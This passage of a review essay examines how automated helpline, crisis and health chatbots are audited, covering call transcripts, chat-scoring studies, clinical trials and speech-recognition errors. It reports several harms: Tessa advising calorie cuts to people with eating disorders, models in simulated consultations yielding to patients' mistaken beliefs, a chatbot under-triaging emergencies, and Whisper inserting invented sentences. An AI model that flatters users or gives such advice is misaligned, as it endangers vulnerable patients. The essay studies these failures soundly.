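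Hepburn and colleagues use the example to distinguish sympathy from empathy, which people often confuse. Sympathy is mostly in the voice, which becomes softer, more stretched or higher. Empathy combines a description of the other person's situation with some sign that the speaker has only limited access to it, such as "isn't it" or "I can hear that". A language model can easily write an empathic sentence, but whether it sounds sympathetic depends on the speech synthesiser, and whether it comes at the right moment depends on the system detecting that the caller is crying. A system like Dora's, in which the language model receives only a transcript, would get almost no information from the father's sobs.

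Hepburn and colleagues cite evidence that callers may hang up when nobody acknowledges that they are upset. But officers have to acknowledge distress while also dealing with the call's other business. In another NSPCC call, a girl had persuaded her friend to come to the phone about sexual abuse by the mother's boyfriend. The friend broke down as soon as the officer raised the subject, and the call ended about a minute later. A completion figure would count this as one abandoned call, while the recording shows where the friend stopped being able to talk. Nobody can know from one call whether a different response would have kept her on the phone.

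### "Talk" or "speak" in a crisis

A single word may matter in suicidal crises too. Sikveland and Stokoe (2019), in *Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis?*, analysed 14 British police negotiations totalling 31 hours. People in crisis were more likely to openly reject a proposal when the negotiator asked to "talk" rather than "speak". They also found that negotiators and people in crisis alike associated "talk" with more judgemental attitudes to dialogue, which fits sayings such as "talk is cheap".

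Unlike the doctors in the "something else" trial, the negotiators chose their own words, so they may have said "talk" more often when a negotiation was already going badly. The fourteen negotiations also involved only a small number of people, however many proposals each contained. The result is a good reason for a crisis service to think about the invitation at the start of its chats, but it isn't strong enough to justify banning the word "talk".

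Garcia (2024), in *Crisis negotiation techniques in interactional context*, follows one American emergency call in which a man had barricaded himself in an apartment with a gun. He told the call-taker "I just want to talk to somebody before I take my life". She answered "okay, talk to me okay?" and asked for his apartment number. She agreed to talk and did not respond to the suicide threat, while getting the location she needed to send help. She kept him on the line for 20 minutes before transferring him to a police officer at the scene. Garcia found that she was less effective when she interrupted him or replaced requests with demands.

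The call-taker would fail a safety test that requires an agent to address every mention of suicide in its next turn. Garcia's analysis gives a plausible reason for her delay, but it covers only one call, and the same reason would not extend to a call-taker who never returned to the threat.

### A municipal telephone bot

Korbut (2023), in *How Conversational are “Conversational Agents”?*, studied a bot that answered calls to a municipal call centre in a large Russian city. At the end of 2019 the centre handled about three million calls a month, and the bot took about half a million of them. It matched callers' words against lists of keywords, could answer 62 questions, and passed other calls to a human operator.

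Korbut transcribed the beginnings of all 100 calls received within several minutes on one day in May 2019. Taking every call prevents an analyst from choosing the most striking ones, but a few minutes on one day may not be typical.

The bot greeted each caller, said it was a virtual operator and asked "What is your question?" Some callers answered as they might have answered a person. One woman said she'd like to cancel her home phone line and asked where to apply. Much more often, callers gave something like a search term, such as "residence permit". One said "water values" slowly and loudly. Korbut suggests that these callers treated the bot as a receptionist who only needed to know the topic, and adjusted their speech to what they thought it could hear.

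A shortened request works well enough for a water meter reading, because the bot needs only a few keywords. On a helpline, it would lose more information. The mother who wanted her daughter taken into care might have said only "problem with daughter", leaving out how serious the problem was and what she wanted.

The bot waited four seconds before each turn, and callers couldn't tell what the wait meant. One woman asked for the phone number of the clinic. After 1.2 seconds of silence she asked for the clinic's public number, and 2.4 seconds later she said she wanted to call the clinic. The bot then began its answer while she was still speaking. She had apparently taken its silence to mean that her wording was wrong, when it was only waiting for her to finish. Callers to the telephone agent that Avgustis and colleagues (2021) studied tended instead to assume that it hadn't heard them.

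In 26% of the calls, the bot recognised no speech from the caller in the four seconds after its first question. The developers had hoped to prevent this by removing a recorded announcement and the beep that told callers when to speak, but the silences remained. One caller said "hello?" twice, apparently waiting for somebody to start. Another had trouble putting her request into words. A third stayed silent until the bot had told him twice to speak, then quietly asked someone near him whether he really had to talk to this "piece of iron" and how to reach an operator. Other callers asked the bot directly for a person.

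The Russian bot told the caller who said "hello?" that it was listening and that she should speak. But when it recognised no speech for four seconds, it said "Please, don't be silent", even if the caller was making sounds. If a crisis line used this rule, its bot would probably tell a sobbing caller not to be silent. The officer who took the crying father's call, by contrast, told him to take his time. The city built its bot for enquiries about paperwork, so this is not a criticism of its design, but a helpline that buys a voice agent should find out how it responds when a caller makes sounds without words.

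### Whether the callers were having a conversation

Korbut argues that these exchanges are conversations, but Porcheron and colleagues, who studied people using Amazon's Alexa at home, concluded that "conversational interface" is a misleading name. In a conversation, a reply can turn the previous remark into a question, but when Alexa responds to an instruction as if it were a question, people treat the response as faulty output that they need to fix.

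Korbut replies that people also mistake each other's remarks for questions and have to sort it out. He counts an exchange as a conversation if at least one participant can make sense of every turn as part of it, and the machine keeps to the basic procedures of speaking one at a time and changing speakers. Callers to the Russian bot could make sense of its turns in this way. They also rephrased their requests when the bot didn't respond. Korbut thinks people using a mere interface would repeat the same action instead.

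That last argument is weak, because people also rephrase searches when a search engine finds nothing. A caller who says "residence permit" may be adapting politely to an odd conversational partner or using the system like a search engine, and the recording is consistent with both. The definition is also so broad that it would include a long call with Lenny, a recorded voice used to waste scammers' time.

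I think Korbut is right on the practical point that callers draw conclusions from a bot's pauses and wording, whether or not its designers meant anything by them. The label doesn't help anyone decide whether a call went well. Albert (2025) proposes a more useful standard, judging AI service calls by the work that gets done in them instead of by how human the system seems.

### Crisis and eating-disorder chatbots

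The best-known helpline chatbot to fail is Tessa, which the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline at the end of May 2023 after users reported that it recommended cutting calories to lose weight. The association had already announced that it was closing its staffed helpline. Tessa began as a scripted programme for preventing eating disorders, and a randomised trial had found that it reduced women's concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran the software later added generative AI, so the trial's results no longer applied to the chatbot people were using.

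Much of the advice from Tessa that users objected to would be ordinary on a weight-loss website. It was dangerous because of who was asking, so a filter that looks for harmful words in single messages could easily miss it. An auditor would need to read the user's earlier messages and check whether Tessa's reply took them into account.

Many people now take such problems to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that, by automated grading, a new model behaved acceptably 91% of the time in a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Such grading is useful for catching dangerous replies, but it can't show how a person in crisis would have reacted to a reply graded acceptable.

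There appears to be no published turn-by-turn study of a live crisis chatbot. Until there is one, developers could borrow an exercise from Hepburn and colleagues, who play a recorded call to helpline staff, stop it at a difficult moment and ask what they would say next and how. Developers could give a chatbot the same moments, and experienced call-takers could compare its answers with their own without knowing which were which. This would test single turns in realistic circumstances, but it wouldn't show how the caller would have replied.

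### Scoring crisis chats by computer

Text-based crisis services staffed by people have much more data, and researchers have begun to score it automatically, partly because few users fill in surveys. At Shout, a free British text service for people in distress, 13.75% of texters in one large sample completed a survey about at least one of their conversations.

In *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*, Mazzer (2025) counted emotional words in 6,618 chats between members of the public and human crisis supporters. Lifeline staff and people with experience of crisis helped draw up lists of words for distress and suicidality. Mazzer divided each chat into thirds by number of messages.

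| Word list | Average count in first third | Middle third | Last third | Effect size, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 3.64 | 2.73 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Suicidality | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.49 |

The effect size is the fall divided by the typical spread between chats. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The falls are consistent with earlier surveys in which people reported feeling less distressed and less suicidal after a crisis chat.

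But words about a problem would probably become rarer in any conversation that moves from describing the problem to saying goodbye. Positive words also fell slightly, which suggests that some of the change comes from people writing less about feelings of any kind. Shorter messages towards the end could explain part of the fall in the raw counts, but not all of it, because negative language also fell as a proportion of the words.

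The lists also don't account for context, as Mazzer acknowledges. "I don't want to die" scores the same as "I want to die". The ten most common suicidality terms include "plan" and "safe", so someone who writes "I have a plan to stay safe tonight" adds two points to their suicidality count, even though the message may be hopeful. Nobody has compared the scores with expert readings of the same conversations.

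Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, trained a language model on Shout's conversations, which also gave it some access to context. Shout teaches its volunteers to build rapport, explore the problem, identify a goal, work on a plan and close the conversation. A clinical supervisor labelled 8,844 messages from 169 conversations by which of these stages they belonged to and by behaviours such as "expressing distress" or "reflecting". The model identified the stage with a weighted accuracy of 88%.

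Its 95% score for behaviours is less impressive than it looks, because it is the share of all yes/no labels that were right, and each message had six labels, one for each possible behaviour. If every message contained just one behaviour, a program that never found any would still get five of the six labels right, or 83%.

A supervisor who knows the stage can see that the volunteer moved on to making a plan, but not whether the texter wanted the plan. For example, the NSPCC officer's advice about taking leave from work would belong to the planning stage whether the mother welcomed it or resisted it.

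Both projects also left out conversations that an auditor would especially want to read. Mazzer's analysis kept only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help, about a third of those that a supporter had answered. Liu and colleagues removed very short conversations, in which they assumed the texter hadn't engaged, and very long ones, which typically involved very high risk. These choices make sense for building a first model, but they make the results a poor guide to how the services handle people who give up quickly or are in the most danger.

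### Two chats with the same last message

This invented example shows what a word count can miss. A woman contacts a crisis chat service late in the evening. In both versions of the conversation, she opens and closes with the same messages.

| Point in the chat | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Her early message | She is scared, alone and thinking about suicide | The same |
| The suggestion | Could she ask her sister to come over tonight? | The same |
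| Her reply | After 20 seconds, she asks what she should tell her sister | After three minutes, she says her sister has enough to deal with |
| The service's answer | It suggests a first sentence and offers to wait | It says that her sister would want to know |
| Her next message | Ten minutes later, she says her sister is on the way | After two minutes, "ok" |
| The start of the closing | It asks if she needs anything else tonight | It thanks her for getting in touch |
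| Her last message | "Thank you, I feel calmer now" | The same |

Her first message contains two words from Lifeline's distress list and one from its suicidality list. Her last message contains no words from either list, so both versions count as improvement. Both versions also go through Shout's stages, from exploring the problem to closing.

In the first version, she takes up the suggestion, works out how to do it and reports that it has worked, so her calmer message follows a change in her situation. In the second, she gives a reason against the suggestion and the service overrides it. Her "ok" could mean she has changed her mind, but it comes slowly and she doesn't say she will ring anyone. The service then begins to close the conversation without finding out whether she has. Thanking it and saying she feels calmer is a polite way to leave a conversation she no longer expects to help.

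She may also mean it. Half an hour of attention from somebody could have calmed her even though the suggestion was useless. We can't tell from the transcript, but the service should have asked what she was going to do about her sister before it started to say goodbye.

Telephone closings deserve the same attention. Woods studied 97 of them on the cancer helpline, including how callers expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A service with thousands of chats could have coders read the last ten messages of a random sample and note whether the person accepted, resisted or ignored the final suggestion. It could then check how often the word counts improved in chats where the person resisted. The sample should also include chats that the person abandoned, which have no closing to score.

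## Written conversations between patients and chatbots

People in distress write to a person on the crisis services described above, but many others now type their symptoms to a chatbot. Researchers have studied these chatbot conversations mostly by coding individual messages rather than by conversation analysis. Their evidence comes from patients at a Canadian walk-in clinic, users of public chatbots and a fitness app, online volunteers acting out scenarios, and simulated patients.

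### What the written record keeps

In a written chat, a message reaches the reader only when its writer presses send. Nobody can talk over it or mistake a pause for its end, so the fault in Dora's cataract question couldn't occur. But the reader can't interrupt either. When a nurse starts giving spoken advice about food poisoning, the patient can cut in to mention diabetes, whereas a chatbot usually delivers its whole answer before the patient replies.

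Text also lacks tone of voice, and it can show hesitation only if the system logs when each message arrived. Even then, a two-minute gap could mean doubt, slow typing or an interruption. Text does preserve spelling, wording and order, so an analyst can still examine how each reply responded to the message before it.

Message coding, like the labelling of Shout's crisis conversations by stage and behaviour, shows how common a type of message is across thousands of conversations. Unless the scheme also records what followed each message, it doesn't show how the recipient understood it.

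### Taking a history before a clinic visit

In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) scored each answer against the question that prompted it, which makes their coding closer to conversation analysis. They recruited 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto and randomly assigned them to a fixed questionnaire, the language model GPT-4 or a medically licensed professional typing out of sight. All of them believed they were talking to a chatbot. Each version had to cover the same 15 questions, and the doctor received a summary before the visit.

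Two researchers gave every answer four yes/no codes, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. Their agreement score was 0.85.

| Code | What the coder asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the answer unambiguous? | Asked about medication, the patient writes "Yes, the pill" |
| Depth | Is it detailed enough? | Asked about chronic conditions, the patient writes "Yes" |
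| Informativeness | Does it add anything new? | A patient who has reported earlobe pain gives "pain on my right ear" as the symptom |
| Relevance | Does it address the question? | Asked to rate discomfort from 1 to 10, the patient names a lump as the main concern |

An answer was satisfactory if it passed all four, either immediately or after a follow-up question. One answer could fail several codes, so some rows below overlap.

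| Result | Questionnaire | Language model | Hidden professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory answers in the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Followed up an unsatisfactory first answer | Not possible | 8 of 37 | 22 of 41 |
| Followed up an unclear answer | Not possible | 1 of 20 | 9 of 15 |
| Followed up an answer lacking detail | Not possible | 8 of 26 | 15 of 19 |
| Followed up a satisfactory answer | Not possible | 1 time | 26 times |

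In the top row, the model looks nearly as good as the professional because most first answers needed no follow-up. The model's lead over the questionnaire was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.085). The gap between the model and the professional in following up unsatisfactory answers was significant (p < 0.01). Different instructions don't explain that gap, because both had the same prompt, with an instruction to follow up whenever an answer was vague (printed in *Beyond the Waiting Room*, Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024).

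One patient came about brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. When the model asked about other symptoms, the patient added constant body pain, depression and anxiety. The model asked for a single rating of the discomfort from "these symptoms", and the patient wrote 6. It then asked how long the patches and balance problems had lasted, and the patient wrote "2 years". The doctor couldn't tell which problem was a 6, or whether the patches and the loss of balance had started together. The hidden professional, by contrast, told another patient with several complaints that they would go through them "one by one".

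The model was also inconsistent. When one patient answered "Yes" to a question about mental health, it asked for more detail, but when another gave the same answer, it thanked them and moved on.

The professional did not follow up on 19 unsatisfactory answers, sometimes perhaps for good reason. When asked about illnesses in the family, one patient wrote "Too many to list". Li and colleagues suggest that the professional may have sensed that the patient was reluctant to go into detail. The coding still counts this as a missed follow-up.

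A satisfaction survey would probably have missed the difference. The 2024 paper reports that patients received the model and the professional equally well, and it appears to cover mostly the same patients, since its language-model group matches in age, sex and education. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the exact rates don't describe current chatbots. Most of the patients were also between 25 and 34 and comfortable with technology, which made them easy to interview by text.

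### Missing context and leading questions

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied what people write to chatbots in conversations that nobody arranged. They filtered two large public collections of chatbot conversations to create HealthChat-11K, which contains about 11,000 health conversations in English, with 25,000 user messages. An AI model then labelled each message using a list of labels that the team drew up with clinicians.

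Users often asked for a diagnosis or treatment first and supplied the relevant history later. One asked how to lower a laboratory value, then mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and that they couldn't do anything about it. Researchers can tell that history was missing only if the user later supplies it. In 56% of the conversations the user sent just one message, so anything they left out never appears in the transcript.

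Leading questions are easier to count. A leading question such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" invites a yes, whereas "What would be the best drug for my condition?" leaves the answer open. About 23% of messages seeking a treatment recommendation were leading, which does no harm if the drug is suitable. Two clinicians read 75 of these leading messages. One judged that 26 asked about inappropriate treatments and the other judged that 28 did, but they both flagged only 18.

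The team coded only the users' messages, partly because many of the replies came from old models. HealthChat-11K therefore shows how often users invite agreement, but not how often the chatbots agree. In one case, a parent wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home. The model correctly said that only a professional should do it, but then explained how to do it. That reply would have counted as safe under a code for "gives a warning".

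*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested AI models playing the clinician in simulated consultations. The models accepted patients' mistaken beliefs, even a made-up condition, and changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. Some of the simulated patients used phrases that few real patients would use, such as "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a chatbot that reasons before it answers might resist patients' mistaken beliefs better.

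### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial of how people use chatbots' medical knowledge, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Nearly 1,300 online participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Reuters (2026) reports that the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used other methods such as an internet search.

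*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and their decisions were no better than the control group's.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations by hand. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. According to Oxford, participants also often didn't know what information the models needed, and struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

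Information was therefore lost in both directions. A trial like this is well suited to tracing the loss because the researchers know everything the participant had read. The loss came before the model's reply if the scenario includes a stiff neck that the participant never types, and after it if the model names the right condition but the participant then gives a different one. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both happen, but too few to estimate reliably how much of the drop each caused.

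The participants were not ill and worked from descriptions of symptoms, so they may have forgotten to type symptoms, such as breathlessness, that a real patient would be unlikely to leave out. But a patient in pain may write less and give up sooner. The 34.5% could therefore be too low or too high for real patients. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are also no longer current.

### A vague message answered in full

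In a newer example, from July 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply had four parts.

| Order | Content of the reply | Position of a patient who stops reading there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible causes of vomiting, then the symptoms of food poisoning | Their own guess looks reasonable |
| 2 | Home care, such as sips of fluid, bland food and rest | They have a plan, but nobody has asked them anything |
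| 3 | Seven reasons to seek urgent care, the last of which includes serious underlying conditions | They may recognise themselves, if they think of their condition as serious |
| 4 | Four numbered questions | They can now supply what is missing |

Now suppose the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection because they aren't eating, and is breathing oddly. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The patient has no reason to mention the diabetes at first, because they think the problem is something they ate.

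"Maybe" marks food poisoning as a guess, which the chatbot could have tested. Instead, it gave advice suited to food poisoning, treating the guess as good enough to act on. The four numbered items contain eight questions, ranging from fever to what the patient had eaten. A sick person could easily answer the first two and stop.

A better first reply might be the single question "Do you take medicine or injections for anything?" It is easier to answer than the chatbot's question about "major medical conditions", because someone who calls their diabetes a "sugar problem" may not count it as one. The patient would probably mention the insulin, and the chatbot could then ask about the last dose before saying anything about toast.

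Hua and colleagues then ran four cases of this kind on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies were to the opening message "chest hurt", and in those all three models asked questions and listed emergency signs. The models were most likely to give advice first when the opening message sounded harmless. When given a short instruction to ask questions first, the models began none of the 12 replies with home-care advice.

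The instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right question. In a second set of runs, an AI patient revealed only what the model asked about. Diabetes came up before the scripted mention of skipped insulin in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. All the models recognised the danger once they learned about the insulin. Four cases with one run per condition can't show how common the problem is, but these models clearly had the medical knowledge and often failed to ask for the fact they needed to apply it.

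*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of people with real symptoms, also found that asking questions helps. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Google chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked for more information. The researchers counted the chatbot as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a health professional. Accuracy was on average about 28% higher in the versions that asked. Standard medical-history questions did about as well as questions the model chose itself (77.5% and 72.1%, p = 0.235).

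Only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases. The score also rates only the chatbot's list, not what the user understood from it. An interview can draw out facts that patients wouldn't have volunteered, but the Oxford participants also had trouble using the replies, which the score doesn't measure.

### Opening, history and closing

*Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with doctors. An AI model divided transcripts of 439 real visits to four specialists into phases, and a reviewer found 94.8% of a sample of 212 phases correct.

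| Phase | Visits to specialists | Conversations with general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The two sides greet each other, and the clinician asks most of the questions | The user's first message often goes straight to a request |
| History | The clinician asks the large majority of the questions | The user keeps asking, unless a designer has told the chatbot to interview them |
| Closing | Both sides ask questions and confirm what happens next | The user usually just stops writing |

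In the visits, patients asked most of the questions only while the clinician was explaining things, usually late in the visit. Chatbot conversations often start at this stage. In HealthChat-11K, requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of user message. Starting with an explanation is fine for someone who wants to know what a vasectomy is, but a person with new symptoms gets the explanation without the history-taking that should come first.

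*Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps* (Spagnolli, Cenzato and Gamberini, 2023) turns conversation analysts' findings about medical visits into a checklist for chatbots that help people keep to their treatment. The chatbot should open by establishing why the conversation is happening, and patients shouldn't be able to mistake a friendly "how are you" for a medical question. When taking a history, it should ask open questions about anything it doesn't know and avoid wording that encourages optimistic answers. Before closing, it should let patients confirm the information they gave and offer to help with something else.

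A user can leave after any reply, so a general chatbot may never get the chance to close the conversation. It could include the check in the same message as its advice. The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested also called for a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The models produced a summary in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it. The team didn't assess the quality of the summaries.

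The lack of a closing also makes chatbots harder to audit, because the record can be identical whether the user got what they needed or gave up. Paruchuri and colleagues found that even after users expressed thanks or frustration, the conversation typically ended with the chatbot's next reply.

### Real conversations and a patient simulator

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style.

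This separation lets researchers keep the symptoms the same and change only how the patient describes them, which they can't do in real conversations. Heritage and colleagues did something similar when they changed one word in a doctor's question. Matos and colleagues used five types of patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how four language models judged urgency. Communication style could significantly change the result.

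A separate test of ChatGPT Health, which Hua and colleagues cite, had similar results. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the chatbot's recommendation was much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. In more than half of the true emergencies, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department.

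Fifteen graders tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The simulated patients therefore write convincingly. But the graders couldn't know what a real patient had left out, so their score is weak evidence that the simulator leaves out the same facts as real patients.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, Matos, work at Verily, which has its own health assistant. Patwardhan (2026) reports that Verily's validation in simulated conversations showed under-triage to be the main weakness, and calls for a study with actual users before broader clinical use.

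### Coding thousands of messages or reading a few

Automatic coding is now about as consistent as human coding for common kinds of message. In HealthChat-11K, the AI model's labels matched each human annotator's with an average F1 score of 0.78, and the annotators matched one another at 0.77. Rare events are harder to code accurately. If 200 of 10,000 conversations contain a complaint, a model that finds all 200 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 298 conversations, about a third of which contain no complaint.

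Paruchuri and colleagues had an expert check ten examples per label, and at least eight of the ten were correct for every label. But a label could score eight out of ten even if its true accuracy were below 50%, so an auditor who cares about a rare label should read far more than ten examples of it.

Close reading can also correct the categories. The patient who rated several problems as a single 6 gave a valid number in the requested range, so a coder who saw only that message would have no reason to mark it as unclear. The second-best answers that people gave Pepper also look fine in the record. The model's question made the patient's rating unclear by grouping the problems together, and a coder would notice this only by reading the exchange from the beginning.

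Some information about patients is missing from transcripts, so even careful reading can't recover it. Chen and colleagues had an AI model estimate patients' answers to symptom questionnaires from the transcripts of their visits. The model found no direct evidence in the conversation for 63% of the items. A reviewer checked 120 items and agreed with the model every time about what the transcript supported. Patients often didn't mention embarrassment or feeling excluded, even though they were talking to a specialist about the condition causing these feelings.

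An auditor can use coding to decide which conversations to read. Software could pick out those in which the chatbot's first reply gives advice before the patient has answered a question, or in which the chatbot accepts a one-word answer with thanks. A person should then read those conversations in full, along with a random sample to catch problems that nobody thought to code. If a user sent one message and left, the service would have to ask them what they did next.

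## Making the transcript by hand and by speech recognition

An auditor can read a typed chat immediately, but someone has to transcribe a phone call first. An auditor who works only from the transcript will miss anything it leaves out.

Park and Hepburn, in *The Benefits of a Jeffersonian Transcript*, show how much a transcript can leave out. At a US Senate hearing, a questioner asked the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh whether he had ever passed out from drinking. News sites printed a fluent denial that ended "That's the allegation and that's wrong." On the video, he says "that's the" twice and then "the" again before "allegation", and he pauses repeatedly before he reaches "wrong". Readers couldn't tell from the printed version that he had hesitated, though the hesitation doesn't show whether his answer was true. The Jeffersonian transcript includes the hesitation and is about three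 times as long.

### The hours involved

Umair, Mertens and colleagues, in *GailBot*, estimate that an expert needs about ten minutes to make a Jeffersonian transcript of one minute of conversation. Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026), in *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?*, gave 11 transcribers two hours each to transcribe recordings of spoken Italian by hand, in a notation based on Jefferson's. Each transcribed between 185 and 503 seconds of talk, or 14 to 39 hours of work per hour of talk.

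A sample of 200 ten-minute calls contains 33 hours and 20 minutes of talk.

| Rate | Hours of work per hour of talk | Hours for 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, as estimated by Umair and colleagues | 10 | 330 |
| Fastest of the 11 transcribers | 14 | 480 |
| Median transcriber | 28 | 940 |
| Slowest transcriber | 39 | 1,300 |

At the median rate, one person would need about 25 full-time weeks. This estimate is probably too high for calls with an automated agent. The transcribers were interns, and even those classed as experts might have transcribed only 45 minutes of speech before. Some of the recordings were of several people chatting at home, whereas a call usually has two speakers and the service already knows what the agent was supposed to say. But even at the expert rate, transcription would take almost nine weeks.

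Correcting a computer's draft may not save much time. In a second two-hour session, the same 11 people corrected the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and added the notation. Only four got further than they had by hand. The comparison is rough, because they worked on different recordings and spent part of the session preparing Whisper's output. Simonotti and colleagues conclude from a fuller analysis that such drafts can speed up the work but don't consistently make it more accurate.

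### What speech recognition keeps and drops

Automatic speech recognition is designed to produce readable words, so it tends to remove the details that conversation analysts study.

| Feature | Usual result in the automatic transcript | How an auditor could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | No mark in the text | Calculate the gaps from the timestamps |
| Overlap | Turns appear one after the other, or words disappear | Listen, preferably with each speaker on a separate channel |
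| "Um" and "uh" | Usually deleted | Listen at the gaps |
| Cut-off words | Often tidied away | Listen |
| Laughter | Usually nothing | Run a separate laughter detector, or listen |
| Crying | Usually nothing | Listen |

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *The timing bottleneck*, tested five widely used speech recognisers on an hour of conversation in each of six languages. None marked any overlap, and they missed up to 15% of the speech as a result. They were especially likely to omit short words such as "mm hm", "oh" and "huh?". An auditor needs those words because they show whether a patient is following or has failed to hear.

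Newer speech recognisers probably get more words right, but they still usually delete hesitations. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of the Whisper transcripts in a dataset used to study hesitancy contained a filler such as "um". The timestamps still showed gaps where the fillers had been, and the researchers used these gaps to measure hesitation, including pauses just before words such as "but". A gap doesn't show whether the person was silent, saying "um" or crying, so somebody still has to listen to the recording.

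A recogniser can also mistake a hesitation for an acknowledgement. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), the recogniser's most common substitution was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh" or "um". People say "uh" when they want to start or continue speaking, and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to carry on. If a patient hesitated after a question about chest pain, the same mistake would record the hesitation as a yes.

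### Word error rate

Developers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In this invented example, a patient says 14 words.

| Version | Text | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The pain is not getting worse but my eye is still a bit red | | |
| First recogniser | The pain is **now** getting worse but my eye is still a bit red | 1 wrong word | 1/14, or 7% |
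| Second recogniser | Pain not getting worse but my eye still bit red | 4 missing words | 4/14, or 29% |

The first recogniser makes one error and the second makes four, so the first scores far better. But its error reverses the answer, while the second's errors leave the meaning intact.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether word error rate tracks clinical harm. They took 298 patient utterances that a recogniser had transcribed imperfectly, 123 from 21 real calls with Dora and 175 from 21 mock GP consultations. Two ophthalmologists compared each automatic transcript with a corrected one. They judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the utterances and settled the rest by discussion.

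Word error rate had a correlation of only 0.21 with these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match. The best of the 28 existing measures, which uses a language model to check whether each version implies the other, reached 0.42.

In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient said "Not throat" but could feel something in the lips. The recogniser transcribed "Not throat" as "not so", which no longer rules out a closing throat, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The word error rate was 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, had been "feeling fine", which the recogniser transcribed as "sitting fine". The word error rate was higher, at 33%, but the clinicians saw no change in meaning.

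The correlation might have been higher across whole calls, because the researchers left out perfectly transcribed utterances, for which both the error rate and the harm would be zero. But a service mainly needs to know which of its errors matter, and the study gives good reason not to use word error rate for that.

The team, most of whom work for Dora's maker, Ufonia, then set up an AI model to rate the errors. It matched the clinicians' final ratings on 90% of 50 test utterances. The clinicians' first ratings had matched their final ones 94% and 80% of the time. This is promising, though with only 50 utterances the percentages could be off by several points either way.

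*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more general measure. It distinguishes errors that change only the wording, those that change how a listener would take the words, and those that change what happens as a result, such as "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty". It runs on a small model, so scoring thousands of utterances takes little compute. A health service would still have to check its scores against clinicians' ratings.

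All these measures compare the automatic transcript with a correct one. A service can use them to choose a recogniser, but not to find errors in calls that have no correct transcript.

### Invented text and unequal errors

Speech recognisers can also insert words that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they examined contained whole invented phrases or sentences. These were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in recordings with longer stretches without speech. They tested Whisper in 2023, so the current rate may differ. In an audit, a patient's silence could appear in the transcript as an answer.

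Error rates also differ between speakers. The clinical study took its mock consultations from *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), which had earlier compared speech recognisers on all 57 of its recordings. These are the word error rates for the three commercial recognisers.

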